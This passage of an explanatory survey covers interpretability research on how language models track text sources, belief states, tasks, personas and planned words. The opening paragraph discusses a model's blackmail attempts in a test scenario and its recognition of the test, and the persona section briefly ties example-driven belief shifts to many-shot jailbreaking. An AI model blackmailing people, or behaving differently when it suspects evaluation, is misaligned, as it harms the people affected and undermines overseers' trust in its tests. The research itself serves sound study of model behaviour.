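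Nanda still expects some real effect, because the unmodified model never attempted blackmail, even in the roughly 52 responses that didn't mention a test. If their true blackmail rate had also been 7 per cent, the chance of seeing no attempts would have been about one in fifty. But these responses aren't a random sample, since the model may have been more likely to mention a test in some versions of the scenario than in others. The size of the internal effect, separate from the effect of the written words, remains unknown.

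## Beliefs about what kind of text is being continued

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised the blackmail scenario as artificial, it had inferred what kind of text it was reading. Most texts require some inference of this sort, usually from evidence that arrives gradually. *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition* (Ray, Riechers and Shai, 2026) gives the example of a text that begins "Do not make". A Reddit post and an instruction manual can both begin this way, but they continue differently, so each further word is evidence for one or the other.

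A source here is anything that produces text with its own statistics, such as a kind of document, a language, a task or a speaker. A source's prior is its probability before any text has appeared, and its posterior is its probability given the text so far. An ideal predictor predicts what each source would produce next and averages these predictions, weighting each by its source's posterior.

### Two coins

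Suppose someone secretly picks one of two coins, with equal probability, and keeps flipping it. The first coin lands heads with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the posterior of the first coin is

prior₁ × likelihood₁ / (prior₁ × likelihood₁ + prior₂ × likelihood₂)

where a coin's likelihood is the probability that it would produce the flips seen so far. For two heads and a tail, the likelihoods are 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. The first coin's posterior is therefore 0.128 / 0.253, or 0.51, and the probability of another head is 0.51 × 0.8 + 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.65.

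| Flips so far | Posterior of the first coin | Probability of heads next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Heads, heads, tails | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Heads, heads, heads | 0.80 | 0.74 |

Each head multiplies the odds on the first coin by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each tail multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so one tail almost cancels two heads. Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into additions, which suits the residual stream because it is a running sum. The last step is different because it averages the coins' probabilities, whereas adding logits multiplies odds.

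The posterior also contains more than a prediction of the next flip. After two heads and a tail, the two-coin observer gives heads a probability of 0.65, which would also be the correct prediction for a single coin with a heads probability of 0.65. If the next flip is a head, the observer's probability of heads rises to 0.69, but the single coin's stays at 0.65. Someone who remembered only 0.65 would not know whether to raise it after that flip.

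Simplex, a research group that studies such beliefs in neural networks, describes an ideal observer who predicts flips of one of 29 coins without knowing which. The coins' heads probabilities are evenly spaced from 1/30 to 29/30. Suppose the coin being flipped is fair. Before the first flip, the observer gives heads a probability of 0.5, which is correct. After one head, the observer gives more weight to coins that favour heads and raises the probability to 0.66. The expected loss rises from 1 bit to about 1.07, then returns to 1 as more flips arrive. Simplex observed this temporary rise in trained networks too, and it was larger when the training data included more coins. How well a model predicts a text can therefore depend on which other sources it was trained on.

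### In-context learning as inference

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3's most likely next word is "Polish". Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that the examples do not teach the model a new task. Instead, they provide evidence about which of the sources it met in training is producing the text. They call such a source a concept and write the prediction as

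p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

where the sum runs over all concepts, or becomes an integral if they form a continuous range. This is the two-coin average with concepts in place of coins. If the second factor is close to one for a single concept, the model behaves as though it had learned that concept's task.

The argument for this compares each wrong concept with the right one. After n examples, the wrong concept's likelihood relative to the right one is exp(n × r), where r is the average log-likelihood per example under the wrong concept minus that under the right one. If r settles at a negative value, the wrong concept's relative weight shrinks exponentially. If each example is half as likely under the wrong concept as under the right one, ten examples reduce that weight about a thousandfold.

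Prompts don't look like training documents. In a biography, a nationality is usually followed by an occupation, but in a prompt that lists people and their nationalities, it is followed by another person's name. Each join between examples is therefore unlikely under every concept, and it may make the wrong concept seem more probable. Xie and colleagues prove that the most likely prediction still converges to the right answer if each example provides more information about the concept than the joins can cancel out. Longer examples help because they add information while the possible error at each join stays the same.

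The proof assumes that each training document comes from one concept, that the model has learned the training distribution exactly, and that the concept behind the prompt is among those in the training data. It also assumes that the separator between examples, such as a line break, doesn't strongly favour any concept. The 2023 survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* describes later work that drops some of the more restrictive assumptions.

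To test the theory, Xie and colleagues trained small models on about 10 million tokens of artificial text from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. When the training text came from only one concept, or contained random transitions between tokens, the models did not learn from examples. They also failed on prompts from concepts that were missing from the training data. This failure fits the theory but also shows its main limitation as an account of large models. If examples can only select among known concepts, the theory must explain tasks that seem new as combinations of old ones.

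The same experiments produced two results that the theory doesn't explain well. The theory's predictions depend only on the training distribution, so two models that fit this distribution equally well should learn equally well from prompts. But a 12-layer transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one token at a time, had nearly the same loss on held-out text (1.33 and 1.35) and very different in-context accuracies (81 and 96 per cent). Reordering the same four examples also changed a transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. The order of coin flips is irrelevant, but the joins between examples in this artificial text carry some information, so an ideal predictor could be somewhat sensitive to order. The theorem gives no estimate of how much.

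### Belief states

Unlike coin flips, the output of most sources depends on what came before. For example, a source of English text is in a different state after producing "the" than after ending a sentence. A hidden Markov model describes such a source as a set of hidden states, with fixed probabilities for emitting each token and moving to another state. An observer sees only the tokens and has to infer the state from them.

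*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a source that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. It has three hidden states, one for each phase. An observer who doesn't know where the sequence started gives each state a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token is a 1. It came either from the "1" phase, which always emits a 1, or from the random phase, which does so half the time. The source is therefore now in the random phase with probability 2/3 and in the "0" phase with probability 1/3. A second 1 rules out the "0" phase, so the source must have just emitted its random digit, and the observer knows its phase from then on.

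The probability distribution over hidden states is called a belief state. Written as a row of numbers η, it changes with each new token x according to

η′ = η T(x) / (sum of the entries of η T(x))

Entry (i, j) of the matrix T(x) is the probability that a source in state i emits x and moves to state j. The division makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Two belief states can give the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later ones. After "01", the observer in the example knows that a random digit comes next. After "10", the next token is equally likely to be the source's fixed 0 or its fixed 1. Each digit therefore has a probability of one half in both cases. But the token after that must be a 0 following "01", while it may be either digit following "10".

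Three probabilities that sum to one define a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents complete uncertainty. With four states the triangle becomes a tetrahedron, and with more it becomes a higher-dimensional equivalent. All of these shapes are called simplices. For some sources, the belief states that can occur form an intricate pattern inside the simplex. For Mess3, a source with three hidden states and three tokens, the pattern is a fractal.

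Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3 sequences and looked for this fractal in its residual stream. For each input, they calculated the correct belief state b and recorded a, the 64 numbers in the final residual stream. They used linear regression to find the matrix W and constant c that brought Wa + c closest to b. The points Wa + c reproduced the fractal.

Linear regression can find spurious patterns in so many numbers, so the researchers ran several controls. The fractal appeared gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20 per cent of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they randomly reassigned the belief states to inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

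The researchers used a second data source to test whether the model keeps distinctions that don't affect the next token. This source emits two random digits and then a third that depends on both. It has 36 possible belief states, many of which have the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the model's representations of these states closely matched the distances between the correct belief states (R² = 0.95) but poorly matched differences in next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). This geometry was visible only when the researchers combined the residual streams from all the layers. It was lost in the last layer, where the model needs only enough information to predict the next token.

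Shai, Marzen and colleagues say they did not test whether the model uses the belief it represents to carry out Bayesian updates. The model also did not have to represent beliefs linearly, since a hand-built transformer solves the second task perfectly without doing so.

Bayesian updating also seems a poor match for attention, since each update depends on the previous one, whereas attention reads all earlier positions in parallel. In Simplex's account, the first attention layer computes an approximation by summing separate contributions from earlier tokens. The researchers could predict the shape of this approximation, which differs from the correct one. In a transformer trained on Mess3, the residual stream had roughly the predicted shape after attention, and the shape of the full belief states after the MLP that followed.

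### Mixed sources

A predictor has to track both a text's source and its current state, since it is uncertain about each. Ray and colleagues combined two versions of Mess3 with different settings. Each sequence came entirely from one version, chosen with equal probability. Both versions use the same three tokens, so no single token reveals which version produced the sequence.

An ideal observer's belief now has six entries, three for the hidden states of each source, and it always has the form

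belief = (w₁ × η₁, w₂ × η₂)

where w₁ and w₂ are the posteriors of the two sources and η₁ and η₂ are the beliefs about the state within each. For example, suppose the first source has a posterior of 0.8 and its states have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 if it is the active one. Its three entries are then 0.40, 0.24 and 0.16. If its posterior falls to 0.1, they shrink to 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. The whole triangle for a source therefore grows or shrinks with its posterior, and the triangles of all sizes together form a cone that narrows to a point where the source is ruled out.

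The researchers trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next token and then fitted a linear map from the residual stream to the six-entry belief. On held-out texts, the map reached an R² of about 0.985 after the third layer, and the two cones were clearly visible. An untrained network still gave an R² of about 0.45, presumably because even random weights pass on recent tokens, which carry much of the evidence about the belief. The relevant result is therefore the gap between the two figures.

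The belief consists of six probabilities that sum to one, so it varies in five dimensions, while the next-token distribution covers three tokens and varies in only two. The transformer had learned the five-dimensional belief even though its training rewarded only the two-dimensional prediction. A likely reason is that, as with the coins, a distinction that doesn't affect the next token can affect a later one.

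Ray and colleagues found the clearest geometry when they started training with unusually small weights. They also note that a network could store the same information by keeping each source's triangle at full size and storing the posteriors separately. The cones therefore reflect how these networks learned, and other training conditions could produce a different geometry.

If language models represent sources in the same way, the assumptions behind sparse autoencoders need some revision. Most sources would have a weight near zero in any given text, so the stream would be sparse in sources. But each active source would densely fill several dimensions, and a dictionary of single directions would split it across several entries.

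### Separate factors

A text comes from only one source in a mixture, but it can have many properties at once, such as being in French, formal and about medicine. Suppose a text has five such properties with three possible values each. A joint table, with a probability for every combination, has 3⁵ = 243 entries, which vary in 242 dimensions because they sum to one. A separate table for each property has three entries, which vary in two dimensions, so the five tables vary in ten dimensions in total. Each extra property triples the number of entries in the joint table but adds only two dimensions to the separate tables.

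Separate tables lose information unless the properties are independent given the text. For instance, suppose a text is either formal French or casual English, with equal probability. One table would give French a probability of one half, and the other would give formal the same, but the two tables together would not rule out casual French.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tested whether transformers learn a separate table for each source or one joint table. The researchers ran five small sources in parallel and gave each of the 432 combinations of their outputs its own token. Nothing about a token indicates that it stands for five separate outputs. They had calculated that separate tables would need 10 dimensions and a joint table 135. The trained model's activations needed 11 to account for 95 per cent of their variance.

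They then found each source's dimensions by varying that source while keeping the others fixed. The dimensions of the separate subspaces added up to 14, and the subspaces together spanned 12, so they hardly overlapped. The model's embeddings had already split the tokens into their hidden parts before the first layer. Making the stream four times as wide gave similar results, although its 480 numbers left room for the joint table.

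In another experiment, a fraction of the tokens were replaced with random ones. Because an observer can't tell which tokens are random, the beliefs about the five sources become linked, and separate tables are less accurate than a joint one. The models still settled on about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. Those trained with a lot of noise later expanded into more dimensions and recovered the lost accuracy, while those trained with a little noise stayed at about ten. Transformers therefore seem biased toward separate tables, even when these make predictions slightly worse.

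This result suggests how a language model's residual stream, made up of a few thousand numbers, could hold beliefs about many properties of a text. It also offers one possible explanation for why researchers find nearly independent concept directions in real models, though the experiment used only small networks and artificial sequences.

### From artificial sequences to language

Nobody can write down the hidden states of English, so the correct belief for an ordinary text can't be calculated. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, avoided this problem by adding a hidden variable to ordinary-looking text. Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents while one of eight unrelated sparse-autoencoder directions steered it at each token. The directions were arranged in a ring, and at each token the active one stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise switched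 to one of its two neighbours.

A 110-million-parameter transformer then learned to predict this text without any information about the steering. A linear probe on its residual stream identified the active direction 58 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for chance and 76 per cent for an ideal observer with full access to Gemma's probabilities. For the belief over all eight directions, the probe's R² was 0.49.

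Much of this comes from recognising the active direction, which takes no knowledge of the ring. A control model learned from text in which the steering switched to any of the other seven directions with equal probability. It reached an R² of 0.41 and 52 per cent accuracy on the original documents. Jerpelea attributes the remaining difference to the first model having learned which directions follow which. This explanation is supported by the two models doing equally well on the text before each document's first switch, where that knowledge is useless.

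Language models trained on real text also track some properties of their input. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random numbers from a bell curve. After about a hundred numbers, its next-token probabilities closely followed the same curve. When the average suddenly changed from 300 to 700, the average of the model's predictions adjusted quickly. The spread of its predictions widened, as though the model had become uncertain about the source, and took about 300 tokens to return to normal.

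Here the researchers also changed the belief, by moving the activations. The activations for different averages lay along a curve. Moving an activation in a straight line from the position for 300 towards the one for 700 changed the predicted average, but halfway there the predictions were far too spread out. Moving it along the curve kept the spread much closer to the correct value. A belief can therefore be linearly decodable and still be hard to change by adding a fixed direction.

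In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) studied stories, which are a more complex kind of text than numbers from a bell curve. After each sentence, they asked a model to rate how happy, sad or frightening the story was on a scale from 0 to 10. Linear probes could predict these ratings from the model's activations on the story, before the question appeared. Steering towards happiness shifted the ratings throughout a story. The representation therefore affects the model's answers to questions about the story, but, as with the Spanish passage, it might affect how the model would continue the story much less.

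The evidence for simplexes in ordinary language models is weaker. Levinson (*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose activations fill a triangle or tetrahedron, and selected 13 candidate groups. Such a shape could arise because different features are active in different contexts. If the shape represents a mixture of possibilities, a point's position in it should predict next-token probabilities better than any single feature in the group. Five of the 13 groups passed this test for at least one of two sets of positions, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

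Only one of the five groups had corners with clear enough meanings to test by steering. Its corners seemed to correspond to text in the first, second and third person. Steering towards a corner produced matching text 42 per cent of the time, against up to 36 per cent for the random groups. The second-person corner was hard to identify even in unaltered text. The group also failed the prediction test for points in the middle of the triangle, where a mixture should matter most. Levinson calls these findings preliminary.

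A model's representation of a text seems to become fuller as the text goes on. Anthropic compared the features active on English paragraphs with those active on their French translations. The overlap was usually greater for the last sentences than for the first. For unrelated paragraphs, the pattern reversed, so longer texts don't simply activate more features of every kind. Accumulating evidence about the kind of text would produce these results, but so would a growing understanding of the content.

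Beliefs may also usefully describe a model's behaviour, whatever form they take inside it. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number inferred from a model's answers, interpreted as its degree of belief, could predict its answers to new prompts. The number predicted these answers well for highly capable models and generally less well for weaker ones.

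### Several tasks at once

If a prompt leaves the task uncertain, the weighted average implies that the model should give some probability to the answer for each possible task. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Everything Everywhere All at Once* with prompts that mixed tasks. One prompt contained 20 additions with the answer in digits, 20 in English words, 20 in French and 20 in Spanish, in random order, and ended with "91 + 83 →". Llama-3 70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of 0.52, 0.13, 0.11 and 0.22, leaving about 2 per cent for everything else. The researchers call this task superposition. It concerns output probabilities, unlike the superposition of feature directions in the residual stream.

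The four tasks had equally many examples, so each should ideally have received a probability of 0.25. Llama generally favoured digits, while Qwen-1.5 72B favoured English words. These preferences might come from the models' priors over tasks. Ability matters too, since on a mixture of letter-picking tasks, all the models tested gave almost no probability to the answers that required a word's last letter. Within the Qwen-1.5 family, larger models' probabilities matched the proportions of the examples more closely.

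These results support the idea of a weighted average, but the weights are not just the posteriors of the individual tasks. Xiong and colleagues trained a small transformer on prompts that each contained a single task, such as copying the second of eight letters. When they later mixed examples of two tasks, the output probabilities roughly followed the proportions of the examples. A strict Bayesian who had seen only single-task prompts would strongly favour the task with more examples. If each example had a 1 per cent chance of showing the other task's answer by mistake, 12 examples of one task and 8 of another would put the odds on the first task at 99⁴, or almost 100 million to one, rather than 12 to 8.

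The model may instead do something closer to counting. The researchers proved that a seven-layer transformer could check each example against each task, average the results and weight its answers accordingly, but their proof doesn't show that trained models work this way.

They also looked for the mixture inside Llama-3 8B. A task vector is an activation that makes a model perform a task when researchers insert it into a prompt without examples. Task vectors from prompts that mixed examples of two tasks lay roughly on the line between the vectors for the separate tasks. Inserting a weighted average of two task vectors made the model assign probability to both tasks' answers. But it also raised the probability of irrelevant answers, and the probabilities followed the weights less evenly than they followed the proportions of examples in a mixed prompt. Averaging task vectors is therefore only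 part of the explanation.

The mixture rarely lasts beyond the first token. After sampling the first token of a French number, the model almost always continues in French. Xiong and colleagues treat this as an obstacle to using the ability in practice, but it is also expected if the model updates its beliefs, because the sampled token is now part of the text and strong evidence for one task.

### Personas

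Simplex suggests that the tone of a prompt also changes a model's beliefs about who is writing, and so changes what it predicts. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) expressed this idea as a formula in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct yes-or-no questions about whether it would make certain statements. Before each question, they put up to 128 example answers typical of one persona. The five personas were a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist and two with nihilistic views.

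The researchers also steered the model. They found a direction for each persona by subtracting average activations on one set of contrasting prompts from those on the other, then added a multiple m of this direction to the stream. With N examples in the prompt, their formula for the log-odds of the persona is

log-odds = b + a × m + γ × N^(1 − α)

Here b is the prior, before any examples or steering. The second term is the effect of steering, and the third is the evidence from the examples. The researchers fitted a, b, γ and α to the model's answers. They assume that the probability of an answer that fits the persona equals the probability of the persona, so these log-odds are also the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No", or the reverse, depending on the question.

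Suppose b is −6, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. Without steering, the persona becomes more likely than not after 36 examples, because the square root of 36 is 6, which cancels b. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds reduces the number to 16. Near these thresholds, a small change in steering or in the number of examples can greatly change the persona's probability, because probabilities change fastest when the log-odds are near zero. This may explain many-shot jailbreaking, in which a long series of examples suddenly overcomes a model's post-training.

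The formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities at steering strengths that weren't used to fit it. The formula also did well on a task without personas, in which the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences had swapped meanings.

The fit doesn't show that the model carries out Bayesian inference. If the examples were independent evidence, each would add the same amount to the log-odds and the third term would be proportional to N, but the formula needs α to make later examples count for less. The researchers also describe steering as a change to the prior, but a constant shift in log-odds could equally represent extra evidence. They fitted the formula to averages over many prompts, and it holds only within a limited range of steering strengths. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and in some models, such as Phi-4-mini,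 it had no clear effect.

A prompt can also name a persona. Anthropic told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. The model replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. With no persona, or as a graduate student, it correctly answered 3√3. In the attribution graph for the preschool prompt, features for preschool led to features for young children and then to features for playing the role of a child, which strengthened the path to "I don't know". The researchers also tripled the strength of one feature for a child speaking and asked the model its age, with no persona in the prompt. It answered "I'm 5 years old!"

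Whether the model answered depended on both the persona and a feature for hard problems, which strengthened the path to "I don't know". This feature was also active for the graduate student, who answered anyway, so it wasn't enough by itself to make the model decline. For the square root of 25, the feature was inactive and the supposed preschooler gave the answer. Activating it artificially made the preschooler more likely to decline.

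## Words planned ahead and continuations not taken

A model may hold information about words several tokens before it writes them. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night,", Claude Sonnet 4.5 finishes the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." A researcher might be able to predict "fight" from the residual stream before the model writes "Prepared". But "fight" would count as planned only if its representation also affected the words leading up to it, such as "coming". The stream might also represent "light", which rhymes just as well but never appears in the text, and each of these possibilities needs separate evidence.

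### Information about later tokens

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023), an early study, tested how much a single vector reveals about the tokens after the next one. The researchers copied a vector from one text into an unrelated prompt and let the model, GPT-J-6B, continue. If the vector at the end of "Madison Square Garden is located in" contains enough information, the model should produce "New York City" even though the new prompt never mentions the building. This worked best when the new prompt consisted of ten vectors trained to draw the information out. With such a prompt, and a copied vector from the middle layers, the model matched its original prediction for the token after next more than 48 per cent of the time.

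Part of this success doesn't require looking ahead, because the test gave the model the correct next token, and anyone who sees "New" may guess "York". A baseline that predicted each token only from the one before it was right 20.1 per cent of the time, so the copied vector evidently added something. The researchers also used only texts where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which probably made the task easier. In ordinary text, the information doesn't extend far ahead. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes on three larger models and found that, eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than a guess based on word frequencies.

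There are two explanations for why the vector at one position contains information about later tokens. The first is that training may reward the model for computing a feature before it is useful, because later positions can read it through attention and make fewer errors. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call this pre-caching. The second, which they call breadcrumbs, is that the features most useful for predicting the present token also happen to be useful for later ones. In a report of a trial, a courtroom feature could help predict "judge" now and "jury" a few words later.

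To separate pre-caching from breadcrumbs, they trained models in which an error at one position could not change what the model learned to compute at earlier positions. This removes the incentive for pre-caching but still allows breadcrumbs. They found clear pre-caching on an artificial task designed to require it. On natural language, the results looked more like breadcrumbs, although pre-caching increased with model size.

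*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for Gemma 2. The researchers trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five positions ahead and found that the maps relied less on pre-cached features than on features that serve the present token. A linear map could miss pre-cached information that later layers use in a more complicated way, so the result is mainly about which features make future tokens easy to decode.

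Probes can also predict general properties of a whole response before the model writes it. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) calls this planning and reports that the probes work better on larger models within a family, though not across families. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, object that a model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on would pass such a test without needing to plan, because its future tokens are easy to predict from its activations.

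### A minimal plan: "a" or "an"

Hanna and Ameisen count a representation as a plan only if it causes the model to write a particular word later (forward planning) and to write a context that suits that word (backward planning). A model given "The capital of Texas" may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But "is" would come next whatever the capital was, so the model has not planned backward.

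Their simplest test requires a model to plan only one word ahead. "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an", because the word after it is "accountant". Of five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the two smallest always chose "a". Only the largest chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it. The smaller models sometimes failed even when they could work out the later word. In a similar task about dogs, they could calculate that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog".

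In the models' attribution graphs, features for the planned word were active before the article and fed other features that promote "a" or "an". Setting the planned word's features to zero made "an" less likely where it was correct. Multiplying them by five made "an" more likely where the model had wrongly chosen "a". Neither change had much effect when "a" was correct, presumably because "a" is the default.

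The planned word influences the article largely through later features. The researchers tested whether the direction for "accountant" might instead align with the unembedding vector for "an", so that the model would need no backward step. They changed the planning features while holding all other features fixed, so that only the planning features' direct contribution to the logits could change. The effects became much weaker.

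### Rhymes in Claude

Rhymes let researchers test planning over a longer distance. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model could write "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The wording changes well before the rhyme, with "a powerful" replacing the "like a" that prepared for an animal. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain backward planning.

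The researchers also injected features for unrelated words into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. In the carrot poem, the intervention worked only at the line break. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder had missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. Jacopin (2026) points out in *Planning or Improvisation?* that the researchers did not document the strength of their interventions. This matters because the best strength varied 25-fold in Jacopin's own experiments on other models.

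*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a test on the soldier couplet. The J-lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line. The researchers then swapped the J-lens components for "fight" and "light". The next word after "Prepared to face the" changed from "coming" to "morning", and the line ended in "morning light". A word the model had not yet written changed the odds between "coming" and "morning", neither of which rhymes with anything in the poem.

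This is a single example. The swap covered every position, so it doesn't show that the model stored its plan at the line break. The swapped component might also have made "morning" more likely because the word often goes with "light", without any working backwards from the end of the line. An experiment that froze the later features, as the one on "an" did, could help to tell these explanations apart.

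### Rhymes in open models

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model from one rhyme towards another using the difference between its average activations for the two rhymes, applied at a single token at the end of a poem's first line. In most models, the new rhyme then appeared about as often as the natural rhyme did without steering. The words before the rhyme changed too. For example, steering Gemma 2 9B towards "-ight" changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

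One of their examples shows how much a later rhyme can affect the present token. After "And stood for years, enduring", the unsteered model was going to write "every trick", to rhyme with "brick". The logit of "every" was 2.6 units higher than that of "sun", which made "every" about 13 times as likely. Steering towards "-ain" raised the logit of "sun" to 5.48 units above that of "every", which made "sun" about 240 times as likely, and the line ended in "sun and rain". Two attention heads produced most of this effect. Replacing only their outputs with those from the steered run reproduced 89 per cent of the change in the logit difference in this example, and 59 to 93 per cent across four couplets. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they usually have a large effect only near the end of the second line.

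To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line of each poem and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Every model filled in a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, even though the first line, which set the rhyme, was missing. When the second line had been written under steering toward a new rhyme, the models filled in a word with that rhyme at similar rates.

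Hanna and Ameisen found much less backward planning in Qwen-3. When they steered the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme up to about 40 per cent of the time. Without steering, the models rhymed about 60 per cent of the time. The researchers then took second lines written with and without steering, removed the last word of each, and had the steered model finish them. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the words written under steering apparently did no more to set up the new rhyme than the original words did.

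The different tests may explain much of this disagreement. Strong steering may bring a model to the new rhyme from almost any context, which would hide a small amount of preparation. The test with the deleted first line can detect weaker preparation, but a line can pass it with only a few suitable words just before the end, such as "in a golden". Hanna and Ameisen also found features in larger models that prepare short phrases such as "in the night". Both sets of results are compatible with plans that shape the last few words of a line more than the rest.

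### Plans at the line break

If a researcher steers at the last word of the first line, replacing the vector for "fright" with one for "brick", the second line will end differently even if the model picks its rhyme only at the last moment, because the model attends back to that word and now has a different sound to match. The changed ending therefore can't by itself show that the model chose a rhyme in advance. Steering at the line break is more informative, because the line break has no sound of its own to match.

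In the largest models Ma and Rui tested from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme word from the vector at the line break. Only Gemma-3-27B depended on that vector to produce the rhyme. Replacing it with one from a poem with a different rhyme made almost no difference in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the vector at the last word before the line break changed the rhyme up to about layer 30. After that, it had little effect, and replacing the vector at the line break changed the rhyme instead. Five attention heads accounted for about 90 per cent of this transfer from the last word to the line break, although replacing the output of any one head alone had no measurable effect.

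| Model | Change at the line break | New rhyme or injected word at the end of the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Planned-word features injected | 70% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Vector replaced at layer 33 | 63% |
| Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B | Vector replaced at any one layer | Near zero |
| Small open models | Vector replaced at every layer | 11 of 1,260 lines, against 4 without the change |

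The last row comes from Jacopin, who worked with models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a word's features at the line break had a strong effect that lasted only one token. The injected word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme stayed the same. Jacopin describes a plan at the line break as "not recovered" and does not claim to have refuted it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) also found no plan when Gemma 2 completed the carrot poem. Its working hypothesis is that sound and theme combine late in the line to select "habit".

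Maar and colleagues could steer the rhyme at the line break in Gemma 2 9B as well as in Gemma-3-27B, so size alone doesn't determine where a model stores it. Training may explain why such plans are uncommon. In pretraining, the text supplies the correct "an" even when the model has predicted "a", so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may encourage planning more strongly, because the model does have to continue from its own earlier words.

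### Alternatives that the model never writes

In the carrot poem, the model represented "habit" as an alternative to "rabbit" but did not output it. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit" instead. Most evidence about unused alternatives is less direct, because researchers can decode the alternative but have not shown that it can affect the output.

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to find a path between two points in a graph, given a list of its connections. Every graph had two correct paths and one decoy, and the three shared no intermediate points. For graphs that the model solved, the researchers tested whether its activations before the answer contained more information about the correct path it did not take than about the decoy.

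They compressed all the activations for a prompt, from every position and every layer but the last, into one of a limited number of codes. They did the same for each path. Mutual information then measures how much knowing one code, a, reduces uncertainty about the other, b:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

The sum runs over all pairs of codes and is zero if the two are independent. The table shows the mutual information for the unused correct path divided by that for the decoy. Short paths had four points and long ones six, counting the start and the goal. Some models learned to predict one token at a time and others several at once.

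| Training | Short paths: ratio | Short paths: accuracy | Long paths: ratio | Long paths: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens at once | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All the ratios are above one, so the activations distinguish the unused correct path from the decoy. The ratios don't show the absolute amount of information, which depends on how the researchers compressed the activations. A ratio of 7.6 could compare two small quantities. The measurement also pools the whole prompt, including the positions where the model reads the graph's connections, so it doesn't establish that any single vector holds both paths. The researchers didn't alter the unused path's representation to see whether the answer changed.

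### Reconstruction by elimination

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) looked for an alternative that the model did not choose in a single vector of Gemma-4-31B, a general-purpose model. Each prompt described a graph with two opening moves, A and B. Each move led through a series of arbitrarily named states to a reward, and the model had to answer with the letter of the better move. Just before the model answered, Sion used a probe on the residual stream to try to identify the second state on the branch that the model was about to reject.

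Sion fixed the probe and the criterion for success in advance. The probe chose from six candidates and had to be right for both graphs in a pair that differed on the rejected branch. Independent guessing would achieve this about 2.8 per cent of the time. The probe succeeded on 2.0 per cent of 293 pairs, while a baseline that used only seven features of the text and the model's choice of letter succeeded on 19.5 per cent.

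Later tests revealed a fault in the probe, which represented each candidate by the input embeddings of its name. In this form, it couldn't reliably identify even states that the prompt explicitly linked to an opening move. Sion then represented each candidate by the model's activation when it processed the name. In exploratory tests, the new probe correctly identified the rejected state in both graphs with an accuracy of 0.688.

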